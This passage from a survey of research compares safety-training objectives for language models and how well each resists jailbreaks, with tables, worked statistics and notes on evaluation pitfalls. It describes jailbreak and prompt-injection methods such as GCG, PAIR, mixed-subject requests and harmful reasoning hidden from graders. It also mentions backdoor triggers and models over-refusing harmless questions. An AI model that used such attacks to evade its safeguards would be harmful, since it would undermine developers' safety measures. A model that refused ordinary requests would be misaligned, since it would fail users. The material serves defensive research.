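Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by inventing a language. Each input has two symbols for operations and 15 to 25 text symbols to apply them to. The correct output is the result of applying both operations, unless the combination of operations and text counts as unsafe. In that case, the correct output is a repeated null symbol, which stands for a refusal. An operation can be safe with one kind of text and unsafe with another, just as "design" is harmless before "a cycle" and harmful before "a bomb".

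The team trained a tiny model (about three million parameters) on this language, then gave it safety training with SFT, DPO or unlearning, which here means SFT with an added loss term that pushes the model away from the rejected output. All three methods used the same inputs and preferred outputs, but DPO and unlearning also used the rejected outputs. The rejected output follows the instruction for unsafe inputs and is the null symbol, which signals refusal, for safe ones, so these two methods also trained the model not to refuse safe inputs.

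The three jailbreaks imitate real ones. The first combines a safe operation with an unsafe one, like asking for the history of bombs along with a design for one. The second mixes safe and unsafe subjects. The third uses an operation symbol that was absent from safety training, as an attacker might translate a request into a rare language.

| Share of inputs on which the model followed the instruction | SFT | Unlearning | DPO |
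|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, no attack | 51.6% | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| Unsafe, mixed operations | 88.1% | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Unsafe, mixed subjects | 100% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Unsafe, unfamiliar operation | 100% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| Safe | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

DPO still clearly beats SFT on the mixed-operations jailbreak, with nearly the same rate of over-refusal. On the other two jailbreaks, the gain is 3 or 4 points, and the attacks still succeed almost every time. Unlearning did about as well as DPO throughout, so the rejected outputs, which both methods train on, are a better explanation for the gain than DPO's particular formula.

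Without an attack, the SFT model scored 99.8% for refusing unsafe inputs and 51.6% for following them. These add up to more than 100%, so the scoring must count some outputs as both, apparently because one correct symbol is enough. DPO and unlearning may have been better at removing traces of the forbidden output from responses that were mostly refusals.

The learning rate also made a considerable difference. The table shows results for the higher of the two tested. At a rate ten times lower, DPO's figure for mixed operations rose from 31.5% to 56.1%, and SFT's from 88.1% to 92.5%. DPO at its worse setting still beat SFT at its better one by 32 points, so the choice of learning rate doesn't explain DPO's advantage on that attack. Jain and colleagues also made the SFT model substantially more robust without further training, by extending the change SFT had made to the weights in the same direction.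 The model still handled safe inputs well, which suggests that SFT had moved the weights in largely the right direction but not far enough.

The team checked the mechanism on real models by comparing the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with their released chat versions. As in the toy model, safety training had separated the activations on safe and unsafe instructions into two clusters. In the toy model, successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, which would explain why the model doesn't refuse them. The Llama comparison supports this account of what safety training does, but it doesn't show how DPO compares with SFT, because the chat models had gone through all of Meta's fine-tuning.

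### When DPO learns the ranking but not the refusal

On real language models, DPO can succeed at its own objective without making the model refuse. Suppose a refusal starts with a log-probability of −60 and a harmful answer with −20, and training moves them to −45 and −25. The DPO margin, which is measured relative to the starting model, rises from 0 to 20, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. By the usual measure, the model now ranks this pair correctly. But the refusal is still $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times less likely than the harmful answer, so the model will almost certainly keep complying. SFT on the refusal would keep raising its probability until the model produced it.

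*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, seems to report a similar result. The model still complied with harmful requests after each of three attempts at DPO, all made before the switch to SFT. In one attempt, DPO ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, yet the model's responses did not change. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and a strong initial tendency to comply. The later SFT data may have differed, so this is more a warning about DPO's training statistics than a controlled comparison of DPO and SFT.

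The earlier experiments with refusals are also either unfavourable to DPO or ambiguous. An extra pass of DPO on DeRTa's triples did little to lower attack success. In Lu and colleagues' multi-turn experiments, DPO let through more attacks than SFT on the same conversations but refused fewer harmless requests, so neither method was clearly better.

DPO has done better than SFT against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model reads for a user. *StruQ* (2024), by Chen, Piet and colleagues, uses SFT on documents with planted instructions, with an answer to the user's real request as the target. *SecAlign* (2024), by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, turns such examples into preference pairs in which the answer to the planted instruction is rejected. Both stop nearly all simple handwritten injections, but SecAlign is much more resistant to injections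 optimised with GCG. SecAlign applies DPO to a model that has already had SFT, so the two also differ in their starting point and amount of training.

The contrast may arise partly because a model that obeys a planted instruction can usually also answer the user. Both responses are fairly likely from the start, so a modest change in their ranking is enough to change the behaviour. Refusals are much less likely in a model with little safety training.

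Replacing DPO with PPO doesn't reliably help either, since PPO's average lead on safety in Ivison and colleagues' experiments came from a single dataset.

### Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model's safety data

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers usually make them safer with SFT on examples of careful reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared this with reinforcement learning. The SFT control trained for five passes on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 harmful and borderline prompts with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1. In the reinforcement learning run, the model wrote its own responses to the same prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, scored them.

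The team also compared SFT with a preference method, contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO), by running both on a second dataset, R2D-R1. AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions whose answers a reward model scores from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests that the model refuses. Higher scores are safer on both.

| Safety score | Starting model | SFT, R2D-R1 | CPO, R2D-R1 | SFT, STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts |
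|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AttaQ | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIR-Bench | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning scored highest every time, but the control, SFT on STAR-1, produced most of the improvement. On the DeepSeek model, the control accounts for 95% of the gain on AttaQ and 83% on AIR-Bench. On Qwen3, it accounts for a little over 60% on both. The choice of dataset affected the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score far more than the choice of training method. SFT on a third dataset, SafeChain, left the score unchanged at 0.37. Switching from SafeChain to STAR-1 raised it by 0.39, while switching from SFT to reinforcement learning raised it by 0.02.

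Similarity between the reward model trained on general preferences and the one that grades AttaQ probably doesn't explain reinforcement learning's lead, which was larger on AIR-Bench, where GPT-4o was the judge. Over-refusal is a bigger concern, because AIR-Bench rewards refusals and the evaluation had no harmless requests that look dangerous. The trained models remained good at mathematics, so they don't refuse everything, but they may needlessly refuse borderline questions. Jia and colleagues also didn't run targeted jailbreaks. The results therefore don't show whether the gain would hold under attack, or between models with equal rates of over-refusal.

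Their SFT results depend heavily on the starting model. STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. The DeepSeek model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so STAR-1's responses were already more predictable for it than for Granite. Granite also started with a higher score. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the responses always come from the model being trained. An SFT control that uses another model's responses may therefore be a fair comparison for one starting model but a weak one for another.

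### The same prompts and compute, under attack

The most closely matched comparison is in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, which proposes a reinforcement learning method called TARS. The team first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a light round of SFT on about 3,600 responses to harmful prompts, with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained separate copies of that model with TARS, SFT and a version of DPO, using the same 2,000 prompts and similar compute for each.

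TARS uses GRPO with eight responses per prompt. On harmful prompts, the reward comes from a moderation classifier that scores the final answer. On harmless prompts, it comes from a model that judges helpfulness. The SFT control trained on eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt, to match the number TARS sampled. The DPO control used the TARS reward to rank eight responses and form four pairs. Its loss included an SFT term on the preferred response, which should help the model learn more than the ranking.

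The team trained every method on five mixtures of prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful. TARS had the best trade-off between resisting attacks, averaged over GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP, and answering XSTest's harmless questions. SFT and DPO barely became safer as the share of harmful prompts rose.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, PAIR attacks succeeded in 5.6% of the TARS model's responses and 27.0% of the SFT model's, counting only responses in which the model finished its reasoning (almost all of them for TARS and 95% for SFT). Under GCG, the rates for finished and unfinished reasoning combined are about 10% for TARS and 18% for SFT. On HarmBench's 400 requests, the gap is roughly eight standard errors for PAIR and three for GCG, counting only the uncertainty from which requests were in the test. Together with TARS's better trade-off on XSTest, this is good evidence that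 TARS still improves on SFT, most clearly for PAIR.

The ranking under GCG partly reflects what counted as a success. GCG was aimed at making the model write a harmful answer in its reasoning section. Sometimes the model did so, then ended that section and gave a safe answer, and the grader saw only the safe answer. That is reasonable if users can't read the reasoning, but anyone running an open model can, so an attacker would still get the harmful answer.

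Another run left reasoning out of both the initial SFT and the reinforcement learning that followed. Averaged over the four attacks, it still had a better trade-off than SFT with reasoning, although SFT was safer under GCG and reinforcement learning was safer under PAIR.

The weakest part of the comparison is probably the tuning of the SFT control. Its learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, ten times the rate in the light first round. The team had rejected a rate of $10^{-4}$ over six passes for that first round because it made the model's responses less varied and limited what reinforcement learning could achieve afterwards. They also tried SFT at $10^{-4}$ and concluded that its results depended more on the learning rate than on the examples or the compute. A gentler run might have made the control stronger, though it would have had to close a 21-point gap on PAIR.

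They also tested whether the reward alone could explain the advantage by sampling 16 responses per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 and running SFT on the eight with the highest reward. SFT was still not competitive. The remaining difference could come from the loss or from training on the model's own responses. To separate these, someone would have to run SFT on the TARS model's good responses from the same starting point. If that run matched TARS, as a similar one matched reinforcement learning in Shenfeld and colleagues' work outside safety, reinforcement learning would be valuable mainly for producing better training data.

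The choice of prompts still matters in reinforcement learning. When the team trained only on harmful prompts, the model learned to earn the reward with short, general refusals, and it then declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Adding harmless prompts with a helpfulness reward fixed this. Adding borderline prompts lowered over-refusal further without making the model less safe.

### Learning from a teacher on the model's own responses

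On-policy distillation trains a model on its own responses without a reward, so it can help separate the effects of the two. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model gives probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to transfer the safety of SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten dangerous web pages into safer text before pretraining, to SmolLM2-1.7B, the same kind of model with ordinary pretraining.

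They compared it with off-policy distillation, in which the teacher writes the responses. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi)\Big]$$

The experiments have no plain SFT run on the same safety prompts, but the off-policy loss is very close to one. Expanding it gives

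$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\big[-\log\pi(y \mid x)\big] - H(\pi_T)$$

where $H(\pi_T)$ is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which the student can't change. What remains is the SFT loss on responses written by the teacher. In practice, distillation supplies the teacher's full probabilities where SFT would supply one sampled token.

All the students also went through ordinary SFT on general and safety conversations. The team measured attack success on plain harmful requests from four benchmarks, then fine-tuned each student on harmless school mathematics and measured it again.

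| Training of SmolLM2-1.7B | Attack success at first | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety SFT | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| On-policy, teacher with ordinary pretraining and safety SFT | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Before the mathematics training, the on-policy and off-policy students were equally safe. Afterward, the on-policy student was 10 points safer. Neither the SafeLM teacher nor on-policy training helped by itself, so the source of the training signal and the method again interacted strongly. The two losses also compare the probabilities in opposite directions, so some of the difference may come from the losses rather than from who wrote the responses.

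These were plain requests without jailbreaks, and the usefulness tests covered knowledge and reasoning but not over-refusal. The result is about how long safety lasts. Later training can also undo what preference training achieved. In the comparison of DPO with steering, Guan and colleagues found that the average attack success rate against DPO-trained models rose by 27 points after harmless fine-tuning. This was the largest increase of any method they tested, although DPO remained the most robust.

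The on-policy advantage was smaller when the student came from another model family. After mathematics training, attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B 11.9% of the time with distillation and 16.7% with ordinary safety SFT. The advantage also depended on the later training data being mostly harmless. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested SmolLM2 on a separate set of harmful prompts. With 10% harmful examples, the attack success rate was 51.0% for the distilled model and 57.4% for ordinary safety SFT. At 20% and above, the two rates were about the same.

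## Are the differences larger than the effects of seeds, tuning and attack strength?

Most of the comparisons so far used one training run per method and a few hundred harmful requests. An unlucky seed can't plausibly explain a gap of 40 or 50 points. But many of the gaps were under 10 points, and seeds, tuning or the choice of attack can produce a gap that size between two equally good objectives.

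### How much a new seed changes

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of seeds on 150 one-billion-parameter models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from 75 pretrained models, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. From each, they made two safety-trained models using the same training (SFT, then DPO), changing only the order of the examples. Every safety-trained model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model recorded how often it failed to refuse.

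Across safety-training seeds, a model's average non-refusal rate had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A new pretraining run on the same data contributed another 2.7 points. A matched-data control starts from the same pretrained model as the new method, so most of the 2.7 points should cancel, but the 2.1 points remain. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $2.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.0$ points, so two runs of the same method would differ by 6 points or more about one time in 20.

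Results varied more in other experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless instructions with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The Llama-2 control in the latent adversarial training (LAT) experiments varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 18 points under the GCG attack.

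The seed seems to matter in larger models too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and changing the seed had a bigger effect than any change to the data or the recipe. That model sends each token through only part of its network, which may amplify the effect of the seed.

Identical scores across seeds are a reason to check the code, because the seeds may not have taken effect. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), three DPO runs with different seeds all scored 51.18% because a bug had kept the seeds from reaching the training code. After the fix, two DPO runs of a larger model scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

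Some teams lack the resources to repeat the training, so they sample several responses from one trained model instead. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, samples five responses per prompt and acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. Sampling probably misses most of the variation, because in Chang and colleagues' experiments it contributed 0.15 points, a fourteenth of the effect of the safety-training seed.

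### The same average with different jailbreaks

Two models with the same average compliance rate can fail on different prompts. If each complies with half of the prompts, the correlation between their per-prompt rates is 1 when they comply with the same half and −1 when they comply with opposite halves. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two fine-tuning seeds both produced 60% accuracy, but only 20% of their predictions were the same.

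Chang and colleagues calculated this correlation for every pair of their models. With only 20 responses per prompt, sampling noise would keep even two identical models from reaching a correlation of 1, so they divided each correlation $r$ by $\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}$, where $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how well the results from one half of each model's responses agree with those from the other half.

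| What differs between the two models | Per-prompt correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety-training seed | 0.984 |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 |
| Safety data in SFT, with the same pretraining run | 0.558 |

For the test in the last row, the team registered a prediction before running the experiment. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the SFT data with the same number from other public datasets, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same. They predicted that two models from one pretraining run would still correlate above 0.811 after this change. The correlation was 0.558, so changing the safety data affected which jailbreaks worked more than changing the pretraining run did.

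The test used one set of pretraining data, three pretrained models and one alternative safety dataset, and kept the DPO stage the same. The drop came almost entirely from one source of prompts. The correlation was 0.390 on prompts from WildJailbreak and 0.821 on handwritten jailbreaks from HarmBench. The original safety data included WildJailbreak's training examples and the replacement did not, so similarity between the training and test prompts may explain much of the result.

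The new safety data also halved the average non-refusal rate, from 49% to 25%, although the team had expected it to rise. With the loss held fixed, that is a 24-point effect of the data, far larger than the effect of a seed. (The judge flags too many replies as non-refusals, so the true rates are probably lower.)

These correlations also affect how researchers should choose their attacks. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new safety-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. If a team searches for jailbreaks on the control and reuses them on the new model, it may miss the new model's weaknesses and make the new method look safer than it is. Researchers should therefore search again on the new model, as an attacker would.

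### How many runs and requests a gap needs

Suppose a team trains each method $n$ times and tests every model on the same $N$ requests. The uncertainty in the gap $g$ comes from both the seeds and the choice of requests. Its standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{n} + \frac{q - g^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods and $q$ is the share of requests on which exactly one of the two models complies. The term with $q$ compares the models request by request, which is called a paired analysis. If the control complies with 15% of requests and the new model with 10%, treating the results as independent samples gives a variance of 0.2175 per request. If both comply with the same 7%, then $q$ is 11% and the variance is 0.1075, so the team needs only half as many requests. *A Calibrated Instrument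 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful.

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating it before running a test and gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. With a seed standard deviation of 2.1 points for both methods and $q$ at 11%, the smallest gaps that meet this standard are:

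| Runs per method | 100 requests | 400 requests | 3,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 points | 9.5 points | 8.5 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 6.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 9.6 points | 5.3 points | 3.1 points |

Establishing a gap of 3 points therefore takes about ten runs of each method and 3,000 requests. With a single run, going from 400 requests to 3,000 barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the seed. The table slightly understates the uncertainty for small numbers of runs, since it treats the variation between seeds as known. It would understate it far more for a control that varies by 18 points, where establishing even a 10-point gap would take about 26 runs.

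DeRTa's 57-point gap at about equal over-refusal and the 21-point gap between reinforcement learning and SFT under PAIR are both far larger than anything in the table. ReFAT's 8.7-point advantage on Llama-3 is close to the smallest difference that can be distinguished from noise with one run and 400 requests, although averaging over four attacks helps somewhat. Rates near zero usually vary less, so a 3-point lead can be real when the control's rate is only 4%, as it was for LAT under GCG.

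Many safety tests are smaller than this. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that common datasets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some papers use as few as 40. When 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Sampling error is also a problem outside safety, in tests with thousands of questions. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

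The number of prompts can also be misleading. Kumarage and colleagues put 313 harmful requests into 12 templates, which makes 3,756 prompts, but a model that refuses a request in one template is more likely to refuse it in another. If results for the same request have a correlation of $\rho$ and each request appears $m$ times, the effective number of prompts is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

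With $\rho = 0.3$, the 3,756 prompts are equivalent to about 870 independent ones. That is still more than enough to detect the gaps of 27 and 36 points in that experiment, but not a gap of 2 or 3 points.

Training with extra seeds takes little compute for some methods. Ten circuit-breaker runs, for example, would take under four hours on one GPU. Attacking the resulting models takes much more compute. With its default settings, GCG makes 256,000 forward passes for every request. A team with limited compute could run GCG on one or two seeds and use less demanding attacks to measure the variation across the others.

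### When ten steps of warmup explain the gain

Tuning can create a gap that no number of seeds will remove, because it favours the same method every time. The best example comes from the constrained loss that Qi and colleagues proposed for protecting a safe model from later fine-tuning. Writing $\pi_0$ for the safe model before the later training, the loss on a response $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

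Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient with each token multiplied by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the safe model. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. Once training has made a token ten times as probable, its weight is 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The loss therefore limits changes to the opening words, where refusals begin, and leaves the model fairly free to learn the rest.

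At the first step all the weights are 1, so the constrained loss trains the model exactly as SFT does, and the early steps weaken safety the most. After ten steps of SFT on Samsum, a dataset of harmless dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%, and it rose only slightly over the next several hundred steps. The team therefore added warmup, which raises the learning rate from a low value over the first ten steps. Their main results compare the constrained loss with warmup to SFT without warmup.

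In an appendix, they tested all four combinations:

| Attack success rate after later fine-tuning | SFT | SFT with warmup | Constrained loss | Constrained loss with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
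| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Backdoor, with the trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |

On Samsum, warmup alone gives 19.6 of the 20.2 points, and the remaining 0.6 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On database queries, either warmup or the new loss is enough by itself. On harmful examples, warmup doesn't help SFT, while the new loss removes 60 points alone and 84 with warmup. On the obedience examples, the two changes interact strongly. Warmup alone gives 35 points, the loss alone gives 10, and both together give 71.

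Qi and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mostly from the new loss. That is right for the harmful examples and the backdoor but wrong for Samsum. Another of their ablations supports this. When they set $\beta_t$ to 0.1 for every token, the loss became almost the same as SFT. Attack success rose to 86.2% after training on harmful examples but was still only 3.9% after training on Samsum, presumably because of warmup.

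Settings chosen for accuracy may be poor ones for safety. A developer who tunes for the customer's task would have no reason to discover warmup's effect on safety, since SFT scored 51.7 on Samsum summaries without warmup and 51.9 with it. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) similarly found that warmup made little difference to accuracy when training small additions to a model's weights, whereas the schedule for lowering the learning rate later in training changed accuracy by about 5%.

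Fraser and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had generally not explored how the learning rate and optimiser affect the loss of safety during fine-tuning. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reported that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and suggested a lower rate as a simple mitigation. A new loss might get the same benefit just by taking smaller steps, so the controls should include SFT with a lower learning rate.

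Searching over settings also creates gaps by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of its new method, none of which makes any real difference, and keeps the model with the lowest attack success rate. With a standard deviation of 2.1 points across seeds, that model's rate will be about 3.9 points below the average. A control trained once gets no such advantage. The team can remove most of this luck by retraining with the chosen settings and a new seed. Testing the same model on new prompts isn't enough, because that particular model really is a bit safer than usual.

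### Attacks that are too weak or too strong

The strength of the attack affects how large a real difference looks. Suppose a new objective halves the odds that any attack succeeds. A weak attack that succeeds 2% of the time against the control will succeed about 1% of the time against the new model. A moderate attack will go from 50% to about 33%, and a very strong one from 99% to about 98%. The success rate falls by about 17 percentage points for the moderate attack but only about 1 point for the other two.

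A strong attack can hide a difference in robustness between a safety-trained model and its control. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached 100% success against circuit-breaker models under an unrealistically strong threat model, and caution that this may not carry over to realistic ones. If an attack also succeeds every time against the control, it can't show which model is harder to break with less access or effort.

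A weak attack creates a false safety gap between two models when it suits one better than the other. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here". If a training method changes how the model naturally begins a helpful answer, the search becomes harder even when the model is no safer. Beyer and colleagues describe a related problem with R2D2, which was trained against GCG. It resists attacks that aim for the same kind of target phrase, but PAIR, which relies less on the phrase, still works on it.

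Small implementation details also affect an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of chat formatting, token filter and numerical precision, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, it was 47%. Mishandling a single whitespace token lowered the success rate on Llama-2 by 28%. Attack code written for the released model could easily produce a gap of this size if the new method changes the formatting that the model expects.

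Attacks with many attempts also give the judge more chances to wrongly count a request as broken. Suppose no attack succeeds, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of one model's replies and 0.5% of the other's. After 60 attempts per request, it will have counted $1 - 0.99^{60} = 45\%$ of requests as broken for the first model and 26% for the second, a gap of 19 points.

The way a model is trained changes how often judges make mistakes about it. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million replies, and the difference between their verdicts varied by up to 24 points across four models based on the same Mistral model. They also cite a finding that judges wrongly flag circuit-breaker models more often than the baselines, which would make circuit breakers look less safe than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges did no better than chance, on average,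 on the unusual outputs that attacks produce. It didn't test defences, but its results suggest that the meaningless text circuit breakers sometimes produce could make judging even harder. Reading 100 replies from each model by hand, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, would catch the worst of these errors.

Researchers on image classifiers developed simple checks after many early claims of robustness turned out to be wrong. A stronger attack should succeed more often, and an attack with no limits should always succeed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that these checks don't transfer directly to language models, because even unlimited automated attacks often fail without a lot of manual work. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

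A partial solution is to plot attack success against the attacker's budget for both models. If the curves are still rising at the largest budget tested, the attack was too weak to settle the comparison. The models can also be compared at a fixed success rate instead of a fixed budget. If an attack takes 10 attempts to succeed on half of the requests against the control and 40 against the new model, the new model is harder to break, even if both eventually reach 100%.

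### Matching over-refusal

Matching two models on over-refusal requires more than one control. A team can train models with each method at several settings and compare the methods' curves of attack success against over-refusal, as in the TARS experiments.

Suppose one control refuses 10% of harmless requests and has an attack success rate of 34%, while a more cautious control refuses 20% and has a rate of 22%. The new model refuses 14% and has a rate of 20%. On the straight line between the controls, 14% over-refusal corresponds to an attack success rate of

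$$34 - \frac{14-10}{20-10} \times (34-22) = 29.2\%$$

so the new method leads by 9.2 points. A developer could actually achieve the 29.2% by sending a random 40% of requests to the more cautious control and the rest to the other one. (Against an attacker who can try repeatedly, this mixture would do worse, since some attempts would reach the weaker model.) Comparing the new model only with the more cautious control would have given a lead of 2 points, and comparing it with the other would have given 14.

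Over-refusal measurements are also noisy. Chang and colleagues found that the refusal rate on harmless prompts had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between safety-training seeds. In the example, each extra point of over-refusal lowers the control's attack success by 1.2 points, so an error of 3 points in over-refusal shifts the estimated gap by 3.6 points.

Two models may differ in over-refusal even when a test finds no significant difference. If both refuse 10% of 100 harmless prompts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 280 prompts, without accounting for variation between seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets the largest acceptable difference in advance and then tests whether the results fall within it. That method would also suit this comparison. Over-refusal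 tests are easy to enlarge because each prompt needs only one reply and no search for an attack.

### Matching the cost of training

The number of training steps is a poor measure of computation when one method does more work per step. A forward pass, which runs text through the network, takes roughly half as much computation as the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. ReFAT's 50% more forward passes therefore add only about a sixth to the computation used in training, and the control could easily run for a sixth more steps. LAT is harder to match because it makes nine times as many passes as its control.

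The team could use the control's extra budget to search over learning rates, or to sample several refusals for each request and keep the best, instead of repeating the same examples. Sampling new refusals changes the data, so the new method should train on them as well. The budget should also include failed settings, since a method that needed 20 attempts used 20 runs. Matching training compute still leaves out the compute used to answer, which matters for methods such as Answer-Then-Check that make responses much longer.

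## Which papers ran the control, and how often the gain survived

Twelve papers in this survey propose a new safety objective and report how well the trained model resists jailbreaks. Seven also include a model trained on the same data with an ordinary objective. The gain survived in three of those seven, survived against some attacks in another three, and disappeared in one. The other five papers lack this control, so their results count as unknown rather than as failures.

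### Which papers count

The table below lists 18 papers that each propose a way of training a language model to be safer and report the model's robustness to jailbreaks. These criteria exclude SecAlign, which defends against prompt injection; the reinforcement learning experiments of Jia and colleagues, which had no targeted jailbreaks; and steering, which doesn't change the model's weights. Six of the 18 papers changed only the training examples, so they have no new objective to test and are left out of the counts.

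The sample came from searching for safety papers that compare training methods on the same data, and for methods that build on circuit breakers or latent adversarial training (LAT). This search was more likely to find papers with a control, so seven out of twelve is probably higher than the share in the whole field. The sample leaves out some well-known methods, including SafeDPO (a variant of DPO for safety), representation noising and tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), though the last two mainly protect a model against later harmful fine-tuning. It also leaves out *QA-LIGN* and *SHARD*, which are mentioned above only for details of their experiments. A paper's absence from the sample doesn't mean it lacks a control.

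"Some attacks" in the last column means either that the gain is clear only for certain attacks or that the paper compared the new method with its control on only one attack.

| Paper and method | New objective | Strongest control | What the control held fixed | Does the gain survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, DeRTa | "Sorry" at every position of a harmful response | SFT after harmful openings | Prompts, both responses | Yes |
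| HarmBench, R2D2 | Refusal training against fresh GCG suffixes | None | – | Cannot be told |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO | Preference loss under embedding attacks | Same loss without attacks | Prompts, both responses | Some attacks (only GCG tested) |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, LAT | Refusal training under embedding and activation attacks | Same loss without attacks | Prompts, both responses | Some attacks (clearest for PAIR) |
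| *Robust LLM safeguarding*, ReFAT | SFT with the refusal direction removed | SFT without the removal | Prompts, responses | Yes |
| Yi and colleagues, LATPC | SFT with the stable parts of the refusal direction removed | Refusal training on unstated data | Unclear | Cannot be told |
| Zou and colleagues, circuit breakers | Rerouting | Probes, but no text-based training | – | Cannot be told |
| Lu and colleagues, X-Boundary | Rerouting plus a separation term | SFT and DPO | Multi-turn prompts only | Cannot be told |
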